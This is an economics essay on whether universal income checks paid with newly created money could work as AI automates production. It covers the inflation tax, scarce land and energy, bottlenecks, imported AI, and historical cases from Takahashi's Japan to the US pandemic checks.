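A government that promised everyone a check for life would be announcing its money creation in advance. Lenders would then charge enough interest to cover the inflation they expected. Most of the remaining cost would fall on people holding cash, or deposits whose interest didn't keep up with prices.

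Erosa and Ventura (2000) modeled this kind of inflation in *On Inflation as a Regressive Consumption Tax*. People in their model can pay with credit or with money, meaning cash and checking accounts. Setting up a credit purchase costs the same however much someone buys, so credit is a better value for larger purchases. With inflation at 5%, low earners use money for 88% of their purchases and high earners for 59%. The low earners represent Americans without a college degree, about 69% of the workers in the data.

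At 10% inflation, the inflation tax takes 1.26% of low earners' income and 0.5% of high earners' income. Compared with stable prices, 10% inflation hurts low earners as much as losing 2.77% of their income. High earners are better off by about 1.1%, partly because they end up with a larger share of the economy's capital. If the distribution of wealth stays fixed, high earners lose too, but less than half as much as low earners.

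The government in this model spends the proceeds on itself. If it instead sent everyone equal checks, inflation would harm low earners much less, but the checks might not fully compensate them. High earners in the model earn about 1.84 times as much from work as low earners. If their total incomes differ by the same ratio, a high earner pays inflation tax worth about 0.92% of a low earner's income, while the low earner pays 1.26%. Equal checks would give each of them about 1.15% of a low earner's income, leaving the low earner slightly worse off. This is a milder version of the case in which the owners stopped holding money.

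This result shouldn't be taken too literally, because it depends on a narrow definition of money and on payment habits from the 1980s, when far more people paid in cash. Wealthy people also have large savings accounts, and if those paid less interest than inflation, the wealthy would bear more of the tax. But people with little wealth still have few ways to avoid it. Bethune (2022) notes that they keep almost all of their savings in forms that pay no interest.

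The cost of new money probably shifts from richer to poorer people over time. At first, rich bondholders lose a lot to surprise inflation. Once everyone expects inflation, people who know how to avoid holding money lose less, so more of the funding for the checks has to come from people who don't know how.

### Who owns the machines?

Shares are better protected than cash or bonds over long periods because they are claims on businesses whose revenue rises with prices. In the example, the owners' revenue rose from $90 to $112.50 after the first round, which raised the dollar value of their machines.

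Shareholders can even gain from unexpected inflation, because companies borrow. Suppose a company owns $130,000 of machines and owes $30,000, so its shares are worth $100,000. If all prices rise by 25%, the machines are worth $162,500, but the debt is still $30,000. The shares are now worth $132,500, which buys 6% more than $100,000 did before prices rose. Doepke and Schneider estimate that surprise inflation in their high scenario would have given shareholders a gain of 9% to 13% of GDP in most years after the early 1970s.

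The protection isn't reliable from year to year. Pallotti and colleagues found that neither shares nor housing was a good defense against inflation in 2021–23, when expensive energy hurt many businesses. But in *Is There Really an Inflation Tax?*, Wolff (2023) compared how much inflation reduced people's real incomes in the US from 1983 to 2019 with how much it added to their wealth by changing the value of their assets and debts. He found no net inflation tax on the middle class or the ultra-wealthy.

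The richest households own most of the shares. Liverance's *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (2026) reports that the richest tenth of US households own 88% of the stocks that households hold outside retirement accounts. International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026) puts the richest 1%'s share of stock wealth at more than half. The bottom half of households held only 1.1% of company shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026).

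Only 19% of families owned stocks directly in 2025, according to the Fed's latest wealth survey (Beren 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). Their typical holding was $30,000. Many more families own shares through retirement plans, but usually not enough to live on.

The richest 1% held $28.3 trillion of shares and mutual funds in the third quarter of 2025, up from $23.9 trillion a year earlier, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026). This $4.4 trillion increase was larger than the $3.2 trillion a year it would cost to pay every US adult $1,000 a month.

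*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites a Gini coefficient above 0.9 for US share ownership. This measure of inequality is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. For US income before redistribution, it is 0.42. Share ownership is much more unequal than income, so if AI shifts income from wages to capital, incomes will tend to become more unequal.

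### Does an equal payment leave inequality unchanged?

Growiec and colleagues also claim that a UBI alone is "neutral for inequality", because giving everyone the same amount doesn't change the variance of incomes, a measure of how far incomes lie from the average. If this were right, new money paid out in equal checks could not reduce income inequality even in the first round.

The claim is true of incomes in dollars. In the example, an owner earns $8.89 more than a non-owner before the checks, and still has $8.89 more after each of them receives 25 cents. But Growiec and colleagues say they want a measure that doesn't change when all incomes grow in proportion, so they divide each person's income by the average before calculating the variance. If *V* is the variance in dollars and *μ* the average income, their measure is *V*/*μ*². An equal payment of *T* leaves *V* the same but raises the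 average, so the measure becomes

*V*/(*μ* + *T*)².

This is smaller whenever *T* is positive. In the example, *V* is about 7.1 and average income is $1. A payment of 25 cents reduces the measure from 7.1 to about 4.6, a drop of 36%. The rise in prices doesn't affect the measure, because it reduces the purchasing power of every dollar by the same percentage.

In a footnote, they acknowledge that an equal payment would "slightly" affect other measures, such as the Gini coefficient, but the effect can be large. In the example, the Gini falls by 20%, from 0.80 to 0.64, because the checks make up 20% of total income.

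They run into a similar problem when they compare a UBI that equals a fixed fraction of total income, with no tax to fund it, to a cut in taxes on capital, labor and AI. The comparison works for the economy as a whole but not for individuals. If 100 people earn $100 in total and the UBI is 20% of total income, their total income is $125, as if everyone's earnings had risen by a quarter. But an owner who earns $9 of that $100 would have $11.25 if earnings rose by a quarter, and has only $9.25 with an equal share of the UBI.

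Their next point, that the key question is how the government finances the UBI, is much sounder, and the example supports it. Suppose the checks are worth 20 units of output in total. If everyone pays an equal tax to fund them, each person gets back what they paid, and the non-owners still have 10 units. A tax on the owners alone would leave the non-owners with 28. Paying for the checks with new money would leave them with 26 if everyone holds money in proportion to their income, the same as a flat income tax of 20%. If the owners hold no money, the state can't raise 20 units this way, because the non-owners have only 10 to lose.

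Growiec and colleagues also warn that a UBI fixed in dollars would quickly become irrelevant in a growing economy. In the example, this happens even without growth, because inflation reduces what the fixed $25 payment can buy.

The choice of financing would matter even more if AI could do every essential task. In that case, Growiec and colleagues expect nearly all income to eventually go to the owners of physical capital, such as computers and robots. A tax on capital income could apply to that income directly, but an inflation tax applies only while the owners hold it as money.

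## What would stay scarce when machines make most things?

Suppose the government moves income from the owners of the machines to everyone else, through taxes or new money. The recipients then have a larger share of total spending, but they can only buy what exists. Money is a claim on output, and issuing more of it doesn't create another power plant or another apartment beside the park. It changes who gets the existing ones and what they cost. This limit was easy to overlook in the economy of 100 people, because it had only one good and better machines could make more of it. A real economy also has things that machines can't produce more of, or can produce more of only slowly.

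### One hundred homes

Imagine 100 households that rent homes and buy machine-made goods. There are exactly 100 identical homes, and households can share one or rent several. Together the households spend $1 million a month. Twenty of them own all the machines and homes and spend $40,000 each, which is 80% of the total. The other 80 households spend $2,500 each. Every household spends a quarter of its budget on rent.

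Total rent is then $250,000 a month, or $2,500 per home. The 80 poorer households pay $50,000 of this, which gets them 20 homes, one for every four households. The machines make 75,000 units of goods, which sell for $10 each, and the poorer households buy 15,000 of them.

If the machines make 16 times as many goods while everyone spends as many dollars as before, the price of goods falls to about 63 cents, and the poorer households get 240,000 units instead of 15,000. They still get 20 homes, and would even if the machines made a million times as many goods, because their 20% of the spending on housing buys 20% of the housing. They could get more homes by giving up some goods. If they spent half their income on rent and the owners still spent a quarter, they would get a third of the homes.

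In this example, rents stayed the same because total spending did. But Musk wants the government to issue money as output grows, and central banks try to prevent average prices from falling. Suppose total spending rises eightfold over ten years as a result.

| | Before | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Goods made each month | 75,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Total spending each month | $1 million | $8 million |
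| Price of one unit of goods | $10 | $5 |
| Monthly rent per home | $2,500 | $20,000 |

The output of goods has grown twice as much as spending, so Musk's condition for avoiding inflation holds. Each year, goods become about 7% cheaper and rents rise by 23%. Since goods make up three-quarters of spending and rent a quarter, overall inflation is less than 1% a year. A central bank with a 2% target would have no reason to issue less money.

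Suppose poorer households live on government checks, and the government keeps the checks at $2,500 because average prices have barely moved. Each household can buy twice as many goods as before. But if it still spends a quarter of its check on rent, it can rent only one thirty-second of a home, down from a quarter of a home before, and the whole check would rent only an eighth.

At the new rent, 20 homes cost $400,000 a month, or $5,000 for each of the 80 households. Each household also spends $1,875 a month on goods, so each would need almost $7,000 a month for the group to rent 20 homes again without cutting other purchases. The government couldn't create that much money and keep prices stable. If people hold base money worth a fifth of a year's spending, roughly as Americans do, and spending grows 23% a year, the government can issue new base money worth about 4.6% of spending. If the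 80 poorer households received all of it and had no other income, each would get about $4,600 a month. After buying the same goods as before, they could rent about 11 homes between them.

### When do cheap goods push up rents?

Rents could rise more or less than this, because people may not keep spending a quarter of their budget on housing. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with an automated good, a good in fixed supply, and a basic resource that people can use directly or turn into the automated good. The rent on the fixed good, measured in the basic resource, rises only if people end up devoting less of that resource to the automated good.

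Whether rents go up or down depends on how quickly people tire of the automated good. If doubling its quantity cuts the value of one more unit by more than half, people spend less on it in total, and rents go up. If the value falls by less than half, they spend more on it, and rents go down. Patel gave an example of each in his interview with Imas and Trammell. People stop eating when they are full, however cheap food gets, but cheaper software makes them want more software.

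Song also finds that a group's share of the fixed good depends partly on how much of it the group owns, because rent is income for the owners. Suppose people divide whatever they don't spend on automated goods equally between housing and the basic resource. A group with 20% of all income other than rent then gets only 10% of the housing if it owns no homes, and 20% if it owns a fifth of them. Song's figures come from simulations with invented inputs, so they don't show how large these effects would be. But part of any check a tenant receives goes to the landlord, who can use it to bid for more housing unless something like a land tax recovers it.

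### Can everyone have a penthouse?

The penthouse Musk promises everyone combines several goods, some scarcer than others. People pay partly for floor space, big windows and a good kitchen, and robots could probably build those for everybody.

People also pay for location. Dramé (2026), in *What Would Henry George Say?*, accepts Musk's argument about inflation for goods whose supply can expand, but not for land. (George was a nineteenth-century American economist who wanted to pay citizens a dividend from rising land values.) Dramé doesn't think this defeats the case for checks, but does think someone has to deal with the price of land. Pratyush Rai, who runs an AI company, is harsher, writing that people with large checks would all be "competing for the same houses, land, schools, lifestyle", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses*.

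A penthouse is on the top floor, so if every home were a penthouse, none could have another above it, and the city would have to spread out into single-story homes. Manhattan covers about 59 square kilometers. Fewer than 300,000 single-story homes of 200 square meters would fill it, even with no streets or parks, and more than 700,000 households live there now.

The economist Fred Hirsch called goods of this kind positional in the 1970s, because their value to one person depends on how they compare with what other people have. Machines might give everyone excellent medical care, but only one household can have the best house on the street. Automation therefore can't fully deliver what Musk once promised everyone, which Gizmodo reported as "the best medical care, food, home, transport and everything else".

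Some people value a thing more because others can't have it. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes experiments in which people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, wouldn't be allowed to get it. In another experiment, where people bid for art prints, being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and of an AI-generated one by 21%. Machines can't satisfy this demand by making more copies, since each new copy makes the others less exclusive.

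In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell adds goods that people use to win contests, such as legal services, advertising and military equipment. If both sides in a lawsuit use their checks to buy twice as much AI legal work, each may be no more likely to win than before. Spending on such contests could absorb a lot of output without leaving anyone better off.

### Baumol's cost disease

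Human services can become expensive even if nobody wants them for status. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol explained why teaching, nursing and live music kept getting more expensive even though the people providing them had not become less productive.

Suppose a factory worker makes ten chairs a day, a barber gives ten haircuts a day, and each earns $200. Ignoring other costs, a chair and a haircut each cost $20. New machines then let the factory worker make 20 chairs a day. If chairs still sell for $20, the factory can pay the worker $400 a day. Barbers will leave for the factory unless they earn about as much, so the price of a haircut rises to about $40. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. The factory worker is no worse off, because a haircut still costs a tenth of a day's wage, but someone who lives on a fixed check now pays twice as much.

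Spending has shifted in this way before. Imas notes that about 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900 and less than 2% are today. Farms now produce far more food, but food got cheap and people could only eat so much, so they spent their money on manufactured goods and later on services. He cites research that attributes more than three-quarters of such shifts to rising incomes, which change what people want, and only about a quarter to changes in relative prices.

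He expects AI to move spending toward what he calls the relational sector, where the person doing the work is part of what the customer pays for. Care, education, hospitality and similar work already employ nearly 50 million Americans. If he is right, people would spend a growing share of their checks bidding for one another's time, and robots can't increase the supply of that time.

Trammell doubts that this will last. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who predicts that once people have enough horses, cheese and yurts, they will spend all their extra income on singers. After a thousand years of growth, people spend almost nothing on singers, because inventors kept creating other things to buy. Imas's category is much broader than singing, so he may well be right about the next few decades. Over a longer period, Trammell's argument seems stronger, since AI would also invent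 new products.

Baumol's mechanism also requires employers to compete for workers. If AI puts millions of people out of work, many of them will offer haircuts, tutoring or elder care, and these services could become cheaper. Baumol's effect may be small even when wages rise. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) simulates automation that raises the European Union's output by 12%. In the simulation, the rising relative cost of public services added less than 0.1% of output to government deficits. Deficits grew by nearly 1% of output in total, mostly because income moved from wages to capital, which governments tax less.

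### Weak links

Growth economists apply a similar idea to production. Most products need many steps, and a shortage at one step can hold up all the others. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the scarce steps weak links.

In a simple version, let *M* be the amount of work that machines do and *H* the amount of work that only people can do. Output *Y* is then given by

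1/*Y* = 1/*M* + 1/*H*.

If *M* and *H* are both 100, output is 50. If machines do 100 times as much work, output rises only to 99, and it cannot exceed 100 until machines take over some of the human work. In a competitive market, the share of income paid for human work would rise from 50% to 99%.

Computers are the usual historical example. Conversable Economist (2026) quotes Charles Jones as saying that the computing power on a desk today is about 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s, but people "are not 100 million times more productive".

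Jones and Tonetti fitted a more detailed model to US data and simulated the future. If AI continues past patterns of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) explains that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

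Slow growth would limit how much money the government could create without causing inflation. At 2.5% growth, it could pay each US adult about $50 a month in new base money. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, which would allow about $250 a month. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones assumes. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

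The historical data that Jones and Tonetti use end in 2023, so their estimates can't reflect what AI has learned to do since. But their reasoning doesn't depend on those data. It implies that an economy can have both very cheap software and very scarce electricians, and that the electricians will be well paid.

Who needs a check depends on which scarce input limits production. If it is human work, wages stay high and most people can live on them. If it is land, electricity or chips, the income goes to their owners. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives a reason to expect the second outcome. In its model, capital's share of income keeps growing even when tasks depend on one another, because machines take over new tasks quickly enough to outweigh the falling cost of tasks already automated.

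### Competing with data centers

Electricity and chips are scarce now partly because AI companies are buying so much of both. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) report in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that participants in an International Monetary Fund workshop named energy, grid capacity and data centers among the main limits on how much AI can raise productivity. Fair Observer points out that a county can receive only so much reliable power before its transmission lines need a decade of upgrades. AI-related products rose from 15% of US imports in 2023 to 23% in 2025, according to Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion* (2026).

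Suppose a local grid supplies 100 units of power, of which households use 60 and data centers 40. The government sends out checks, and households now want 70 units at the current price. The grid can't supply 110, so the price rises until somebody uses less. If data center operators expect very high profits, they won't cut back much, so households end up with little more power than before and much of their extra money goes to the power company.

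The same competition occurs across the whole economy. In his interview, Patel considers a future in which investing in data centers earns 30% a year. An investor who spends $100 on consumption then gives up $130 next year, so many wealthy people will prefer to invest. Patel observes that Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits for him to spend, but would rather it build data centers. Like the island's owners with their rockets, investors who do this leave fewer resources for everyone else's consumption.

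But unlike rockets, data centers and power plants add to later output. A shortage of chips can end when new factories open, and better software can end it sooner by getting more work out of each chip. In one of Song's simulations, demand for AI is fixed while chips become more productive, and income from owning chips falls almost to zero. In another, chips put a hard limit on how much AI people can use, and income from owning them rises by more than a third. Raw materials may not be a large constraint overall. Trammell notes that mining makes up only 1.2% of US GDP, though he thinks natural resources could in principle come to dominate it.

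Large checks would therefore help consumers most after the build-up, when there is more capacity to share. During the build-up, the government would have to discourage some investment, through higher interest rates or taxes, to free up the capacity needed to produce what people would buy with the checks.

### Paying for AI in a foreign currency

A country that rents its AI from abroad has a further problem, because its government can't create the money that foreign suppliers want. Suppose the country earns $10 billion a year from exports and spends $4 billion on foreign AI services and $6 billion on other imports. Its central bank then creates pesos and gives them to every resident. If people try to buy twice as many imports, they need $20 billion, but exports still bring in $10 billion. Unless foreigners lend or invest the difference, the peso loses value until residents can afford only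 $10 billion of imports again. The new pesos can change which residents get the imports without increasing the total.

Many countries could depend on imported AI. Quach and Huang (2026), in *AI-as-a-Service*, cite estimates that the US, China and Western Europe produce 62% of AI output, and that imports could meet up to 78% of demand in countries that import more AI than they export. They warn that foreign providers can raise prices, change the terms or withdraw a service. The Pioneer's *AI’s hidden cost for India* compares AI to imported energy because companies pay for it every month, often in foreign currency.

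Borrowing can postpone the adjustment. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models a developing country whose foreign debt grows when AI imports and domestic spending together exceed what it produces for trade, and whose lenders charge more interest as the debt grows. Cheaper AI doesn't necessarily help, because companies may replace so many workers with it that total spending on AI rises.

A weaker currency also raises inflation directly. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) adds the cost of imported AI to a standard equation for inflation. If AI makes up a tenth of companies' costs and the currency loses 10% of its value after adjusting for prices, the equation implies about 0.09 percentage points of extra inflation in a quarter. This effect is modest but would grow as companies used AI for more of their work.

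Over time, foreigners may also come to own much of the country's capital. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country like the UK that pays license fees to foreign AI companies. The fees take about an eighth of output, and foreigners' share of the country's capital rises to about 70%. If the fees grow to a quarter of output or more as automation advances, foreigners end up owning almost all the capital. Creating new pounds could not easily reverse this, because the foreign owners hold shares whose value rises with prices.

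The outlook is better if AI makes the country's own exporters more productive. The Asset describes research suggesting that emerging economies may also gain from cheaper AI-intensive imports. Trammell proposes that poorer countries invest in the AI supply chain now so that they have some foreign income to pay their bills. The US has less to worry about because its AI companies charge in dollars, but it still imports many of its chips.

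### Could machines make land less scarce?

Optimists reply that people have escaped many shortages by finding substitutes. Trammell mentions animal power, coal, oil, natural gas and solar energy, each of which reduced demand for an earlier source. Farmers also learned to grow more food on less land. Trammell thinks a good in fixed supply rarely comes to dominate the economy, because as its price rises, others can earn more by inventing an alternative.

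Housing could partly follow this pattern. Robots might make it much cheaper to build upward, and cheap energy would help provide heating, cooling and water in places where few people now want to live. In the example of 100 homes, building another 100 would halve the rent at any given level of spending, and the poorer households, with 20% of the spending, would get 40 homes.

Faster transport would increase the supply of well-placed land. At 30 kilometers an hour, someone can live up to 15 kilometers from the center and reach it in half an hour. At 60 kilometers an hour, they can live up to 30 kilometers away, which makes the circle of land within reach four times as large. Location might also matter less. Patel argues that a house is valuable mainly because its land is close to other people, and that this closeness will do little for production once machines do most of the work. People who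 no longer commute could live wherever homes are cheap.

These changes would help with ordinary homes, provided that local governments allow the construction. In many expensive cities, zoning rules already prevent owners from building taller buildings they could afford, and cheaper robots won't change those rules. More homes also wouldn't reduce the demand for the most prestigious addresses. If AI makes a few people enormously rich, they can bid up the price of a penthouse overlooking Central Park much faster than the government can increase everyone's checks.

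## What happened when governments paid people with new money?

How much a check can buy depends on how far supply can grow, and nobody can observe that in an automated economy that doesn't exist yet. No government has done quite what Musk proposes, but several have done parts of it. Some financed spending with new money, and others sent cash to nearly everyone. Two field programs show how local supply responds to extra demand, because they put large sums into poor villages, although they used existing money from outside.

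| Episode | Size | Source of the money | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1932–36 | Deficits of almost 3% of output at their peak, before interest | Bonds sold to the central bank | A lot at first |
| Alberta, 1936 | Less than $1 per adult | Certificates issued by the province | A lot |
| Germany, 1921–23 | Nearly all government spending by the end | Central bank | Little, and output fell in 1923 |
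| Zimbabwe, 2000s | About three-quarters of output in 2006 | Central bank | Productive capacity was shrinking |
| US, 2020–21 | Checks worth almost 4% of a year's output | Borrowing, while the Fed bought bonds | A lot in 2020, much less in 2021 |
| Iran, from 2010 | Roughly 6% of output a year at first | Mostly higher energy prices | Little, and sanctions reduced output |
| Kenya, 2014–17 | 16% of local output in the peak year | Donors outside the area | A lot |
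| Philippines, from 2009 | 13% of village income | National government | Little for fresh food |

### Japan under Takahashi

Japan returned to the gold standard in 1930 and fell into a depression. Consumer prices dropped by an average of 11% a year in 1930–31. Korekiyo Takahashi, who became finance minister in December 1931, took Japan off gold at once, and 100 yen soon bought $20 to $30 instead of $49. Government spending, excluding debt service, rose from 9.4% of national output in 1931 to 12.1% in 1932. From November 1932, the Bank of Japan bought new bonds directly from the government with money it created.

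*Lessons from the Inoue Zaisei and the Takahashi Zaisei*, by Iwata, Okada and colleagues, reports that the economy grew by an average of 7.2% a year during Takahashi's term. Inflation was only 2%, which was welcome after two years of falling prices. The money supply grew by 5.6% a year, more slowly than output. Musk expects no inflation under that condition, but prices still rose, so velocity, the rate at which money changes hands, must have increased by about 3.5% a year.

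Economists disagree about how much of the recovery came from the new money. Iwata and colleagues give most of the credit to a change in expectations. Once people believed that the government wanted prices to rise, they had less reason to put off spending. Expected inflation jumped in April 1932, a month after Takahashi announced that the central bank would buy bonds and well before it bought any. (Kikuo Iwata had long argued for a similar policy in modern Japan, and later became a deputy governor of its central bank.)

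Shibamoto and Shizume (2014), in *Exchange Rate Adjustment, Monetary Policy and Fiscal Stimulus*, tried to separate the effects of the policies statistically, using monthly data from 1920 to 1936. They found that the cheaper yen had the strongest effect, that government spending did little, and that money mostly grew in response to other changes. But they cite an earlier study by Myung Soo Cha that used a similar method and found that government spending mattered most. Because several large changes happened in one country in one year, the data may not be enough to show which mattered most.

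The scheme is also a doubtful case of monetary financing. *Policy Debates on Public Finance*, which draws on the archives of the Bank of Japan and the finance ministry, disputes the usual story that Takahashi forced it on a reluctant central bank. The bank was confident that it could control the money supply by selling the bonds to private investors later. Those sales took the new money back, so the government had in effect borrowed from the investors.

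This worked only while investors wanted the bonds. By 1935 Takahashi thought they had bought nearly as many as they wanted. Time magazine reported that he reminded the army and navy ministers of their promise to reconsider their budgets when investors wanted no more. He had already slowed the growth of military spending, and he warned that issuing too many bonds would lead to an inflationary spiral. In February 1936, army officers assassinated him.

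Takahashi's successor gave the military the funding it asked for and had the Bank of Japan buy the bonds. Military spending rose from 5.4% of output in 1936 to 13.8% in 1937. Between 1936 and 1940, inflation averaged about 10% and growth slowed to 4.5%. Household consumption fell from about 72% of output under Takahashi to less than 60% in 1940, so the new money was now moving resources from households to the military rather than putting idle resources to work.

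Some historians blame Takahashi for creating the arrangement, and others blame only his successor. In *Sustainability of Public Debt*, Shizume (2007) found that the government had improved its budget balance when its debt grew, but stopped doing so in 1932, at the beginning of Takahashi's term. Shizume (2009) attributes the eventual loss of fiscal discipline to easy central bank credit without other rules to restrain spending. After the war, inflation made the government's yen debts worthless.

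Japan's experience is good evidence that a government can create money in a slump without causing much inflation. It is weaker evidence about the effects of sending people checks, because Takahashi spent the money on the military and public works.

### Alberta's prosperity certificates

In Alberta, William Aberhart, a preacher who had adopted Douglas's ideas, promised to pay every adult $25 a month, and his Social Credit party won 56 of the 63 seats in the 1935 election. But the province didn't have the money, according to Taproot Edmonton's *A moment in history* (2023). With roughly 400,000 adults, the dividend would have cost about $10 million a month.

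In August 1936 Aberhart's government tried a much smaller scheme, printing "prosperity certificates" and using them to pay unemployed men for road work. The authorizing bill (Legislative Assembly of Alberta, 1936) capped the total at $2 million. The first issue was 250,000 certificates of $1 each, which would have covered less than a day of the promised dividend. The Wanganui Chronicle, a New Zealand newspaper, reported the government as saying that if the certificates succeeded, they would lead to social credit dividends.

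Each week, the holder of a certificate had to stick a one-cent stamp on the back, a requirement Douglas had not proposed. After 104 weeks, the province would redeem a fully stamped certificate for $1. The stamps made it costly to keep a certificate, so people had a reason to spend it quickly. The province would also collect $1.04 in stamp sales for each $1 certificate it redeemed, more than recovering its money.

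Most merchants refused to take the certificates. They had to restock from wholesalers in other provinces, who had already said they wouldn't accept them, according to a newspaper report headed *Prosperity Plan Fails*. The local chamber of commerce also argued that issuing the certificates was illegal because only the federal government could issue currency.

In September the province offered to exchange the certificates for ordinary Canadian dollars. The Press Association's *Alberta's Finances* reported that shops then accepted them a little more readily, but people cashed so many that few seemed likely to stay in circulation. Other people used theirs to pay taxes. By November a large share had gone out of use, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1936).

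Alberta had plenty of idle workers, and the certificates caused no noticeable inflation, but this is little evidence for or against Douglas's theory because the province issued a tiny amount and hardly anyone wanted to hold them. Buiter's third condition for helicopter money is that money must have some value. The certificates had value mainly because the province promised to exchange them for a currency it could not create. A US state that wanted to pay its own universal high income would have the same problem.

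### Germany and Zimbabwe

Opponents of printing money usually point to Germany in 1923 or Zimbabwe in 2008. Supporters reply that output collapsed in both countries, whereas AI is supposed to increase output greatly. Both sides have a point, but supporters leave out most of what happened.

Germany came out of the First World War with large debts and owed reparations to the victors. Its government spent far more than it raised in taxes, and the central bank covered much of the difference. This seemed to work for a while. Unemployment was very low in 1922 and the cheap mark helped exporters, though prices were already rising fast.

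In January 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, to collect reparations. The German government called on workers there to stop cooperating and supported them with newly printed money. This is an uncomfortable parallel for a basic income, because the state was creating money to pay people who weren't working. But no machines had taken over their work, so the payments added to demand while the supply of coal and steel fell.

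German industrial output fell by about a third in 1923. If money and velocity had stayed constant, the equation of exchange implies that prices would have risen by half. They rose several hundred million times. The fall in output directly explains only a tiny part of that, but it did more damage through the budget. The government lost tax revenue and took on the cost of the resistance, and it printed money to fill the gap. As people tried to get rid of their marks, taxes lost their value before the government could spend them. By October, taxes covered only about 1% of its spending.

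The hyperinflation ended in November 1923, when Germany introduced a new currency and strictly limited how much the government could borrow from the issuing bank. Thomas Sargent has pointed out that the money stock kept growing quickly afterward, but prices hardly rose. People who had been spending money as soon as they got it were willing to hold it again. They believed the government would stop printing money to fund its spending, and it soon balanced its budget.

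Zimbabwe's crisis began with a fall in production. From 2000 the government seized most of the country's large commercial farms, and harvests and exports fell sharply. Over the decade the economy shrank by roughly 40%. Meanwhile, the central bank paid for cheap loans to farmers, support for state companies and much else. An International Monetary Fund economist estimated that the bank's losses on these activities reached 75% of GDP in 2006.

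A 40% drop in output would raise prices by about two-thirds if the amount of money and how fast people spent it didn't change. Hanke estimated that prices in Zimbabwe were doubling about once a day in November 2008. The government had imposed price controls in 2007, which emptied the shops. People turned to US dollars and other foreign money, and in 2009 the government gave up its own currency.

In both countries, the government had commitments it wouldn't cut and kept issuing money to meet them as the money's purchasing power fell. An AI boom would remove the original cause, since output would be growing. But a government that had promised checks with fixed purchasing power could get into the same position if growth stopped, or if people no longer wanted to hold its money.

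### America's pandemic checks

The recent case most relevant to Musk is the US pandemic relief checks. The government sent most adults $1,200 in the spring of 2020, $600 around the end of that year, and $1,400 from March 2021. The total of $3,200 is a little more than three months of the $1,000 monthly payment considered earlier. The checks cost about $800 billion and were part of three much larger relief packages, which *What caused the U.S. pandemic-era inflation?* (Bernanke and Blanchard, 2023) puts at $2.2 trillion, $0.9 trillion and $1.9 trillion.

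The Treasury borrowed to pay for all this, but the Fed bought about $3.3 trillion of Treasury debt over the same two years. The resulting balance sheets looked much like those of monetary financing, but the purchases didn't meet Vlieghe's test for it, because the Fed was pursuing its own targets and reversed course when inflation rose. Starting in March 2022, it raised its interest rate from near zero to above 5% and began to shrink its bond holdings.

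When the first checks went out, unemployment was nearly 15% and many shops and restaurants were closed. People saved much of the money, and inflation stayed very low. The third and largest check came when unemployment was down to about 6% and output was close to its pre-pandemic level. In February 2021 Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, warned that the proposed package was at least three times the shortfall in output. Inflation peaked at 9.1% in June 2022.

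The equation of exchange helps explain the delay. M2 grew by about 40% in two years, but prices hardly moved at first because velocity fell. By 2024, velocity had almost recovered. M2 was still more than a third larger than before the pandemic and output was only about 11% larger, so prices had to be almost 20% higher. This arithmetic doesn't prove that the new money caused the inflation, but it shows how misleading the stable prices of 2020 were.

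Economists have tried to work out the causes of the inflation in several ways. Bernanke and Blanchard (a former Fed chair and a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund) built a model of how wages, prices and expectations affect one another. They found that most of the initial surge came from jumps in the prices of energy, food and other goods, which wages hadn't caused. Most of the earlier debate had been about whether the relief packages would overheat the labor market and push up wages, but they found that this explained little of the surge.

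Tight labor markets mattered more later, because their effect on inflation fades slowly. Axios' *Top economists give clues on what's next for global inflation* (2024) reports that a follow-up study of other countries reached a similar conclusion. Firms in most of those countries were short of workers, but this did little to set off the inflation.

The checks may have helped cause the price shocks, so this result doesn't show that they were harmless. Suppose a computer chip shortage holds car production at 100 cars a week, and checks raise the number of people who want one at the current price from 100 to 120. Car prices jump although car workers' wages haven't changed. In the model, this counts as a price shock, but it took both the shortage and the checks to cause it. Bernanke and Blanchard themselves write that commodity prices rose partly because of strong demand, and that other prices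 jumped because changes in demand ran into limited supply.

Research by Adam Shapiro at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco comes closer to separating supply from demand. When the price of a category of consumer spending was unexpectedly high, he attributed the rise to demand if people bought more than expected and to supply if they bought less. In June 2022 he estimated that supply explained about half of the increase in inflation above its usual level and demand about a third, with the rest unclear. His method can't measure how much of the demand came from the checks.

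Òscar Jordà and colleagues at the same bank compared the US with other rich countries. All of them had disrupted supply chains, but US households received much more income support, and US inflation rose earlier and further. In March 2022, the researchers estimated that this support, which included unemployment benefits and other aid as well as checks, may have added about 3 percentage points to US inflation by the end of 2021. The estimate is quite uncertain. They also thought that without the support, the economy might have fallen into deflation and grown more slowly.

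These estimates answer different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. A reasonable reading is that the payments did little to raise prices while the economy was deeply depressed, but contributed substantially to inflation once demand for goods exceeded what factories and ports could deliver. This is a reason for caution about sending checks before automation has raised output. It is weaker evidence about what would happen afterward, because the pandemic restricted supply and AI is expected to expand it.

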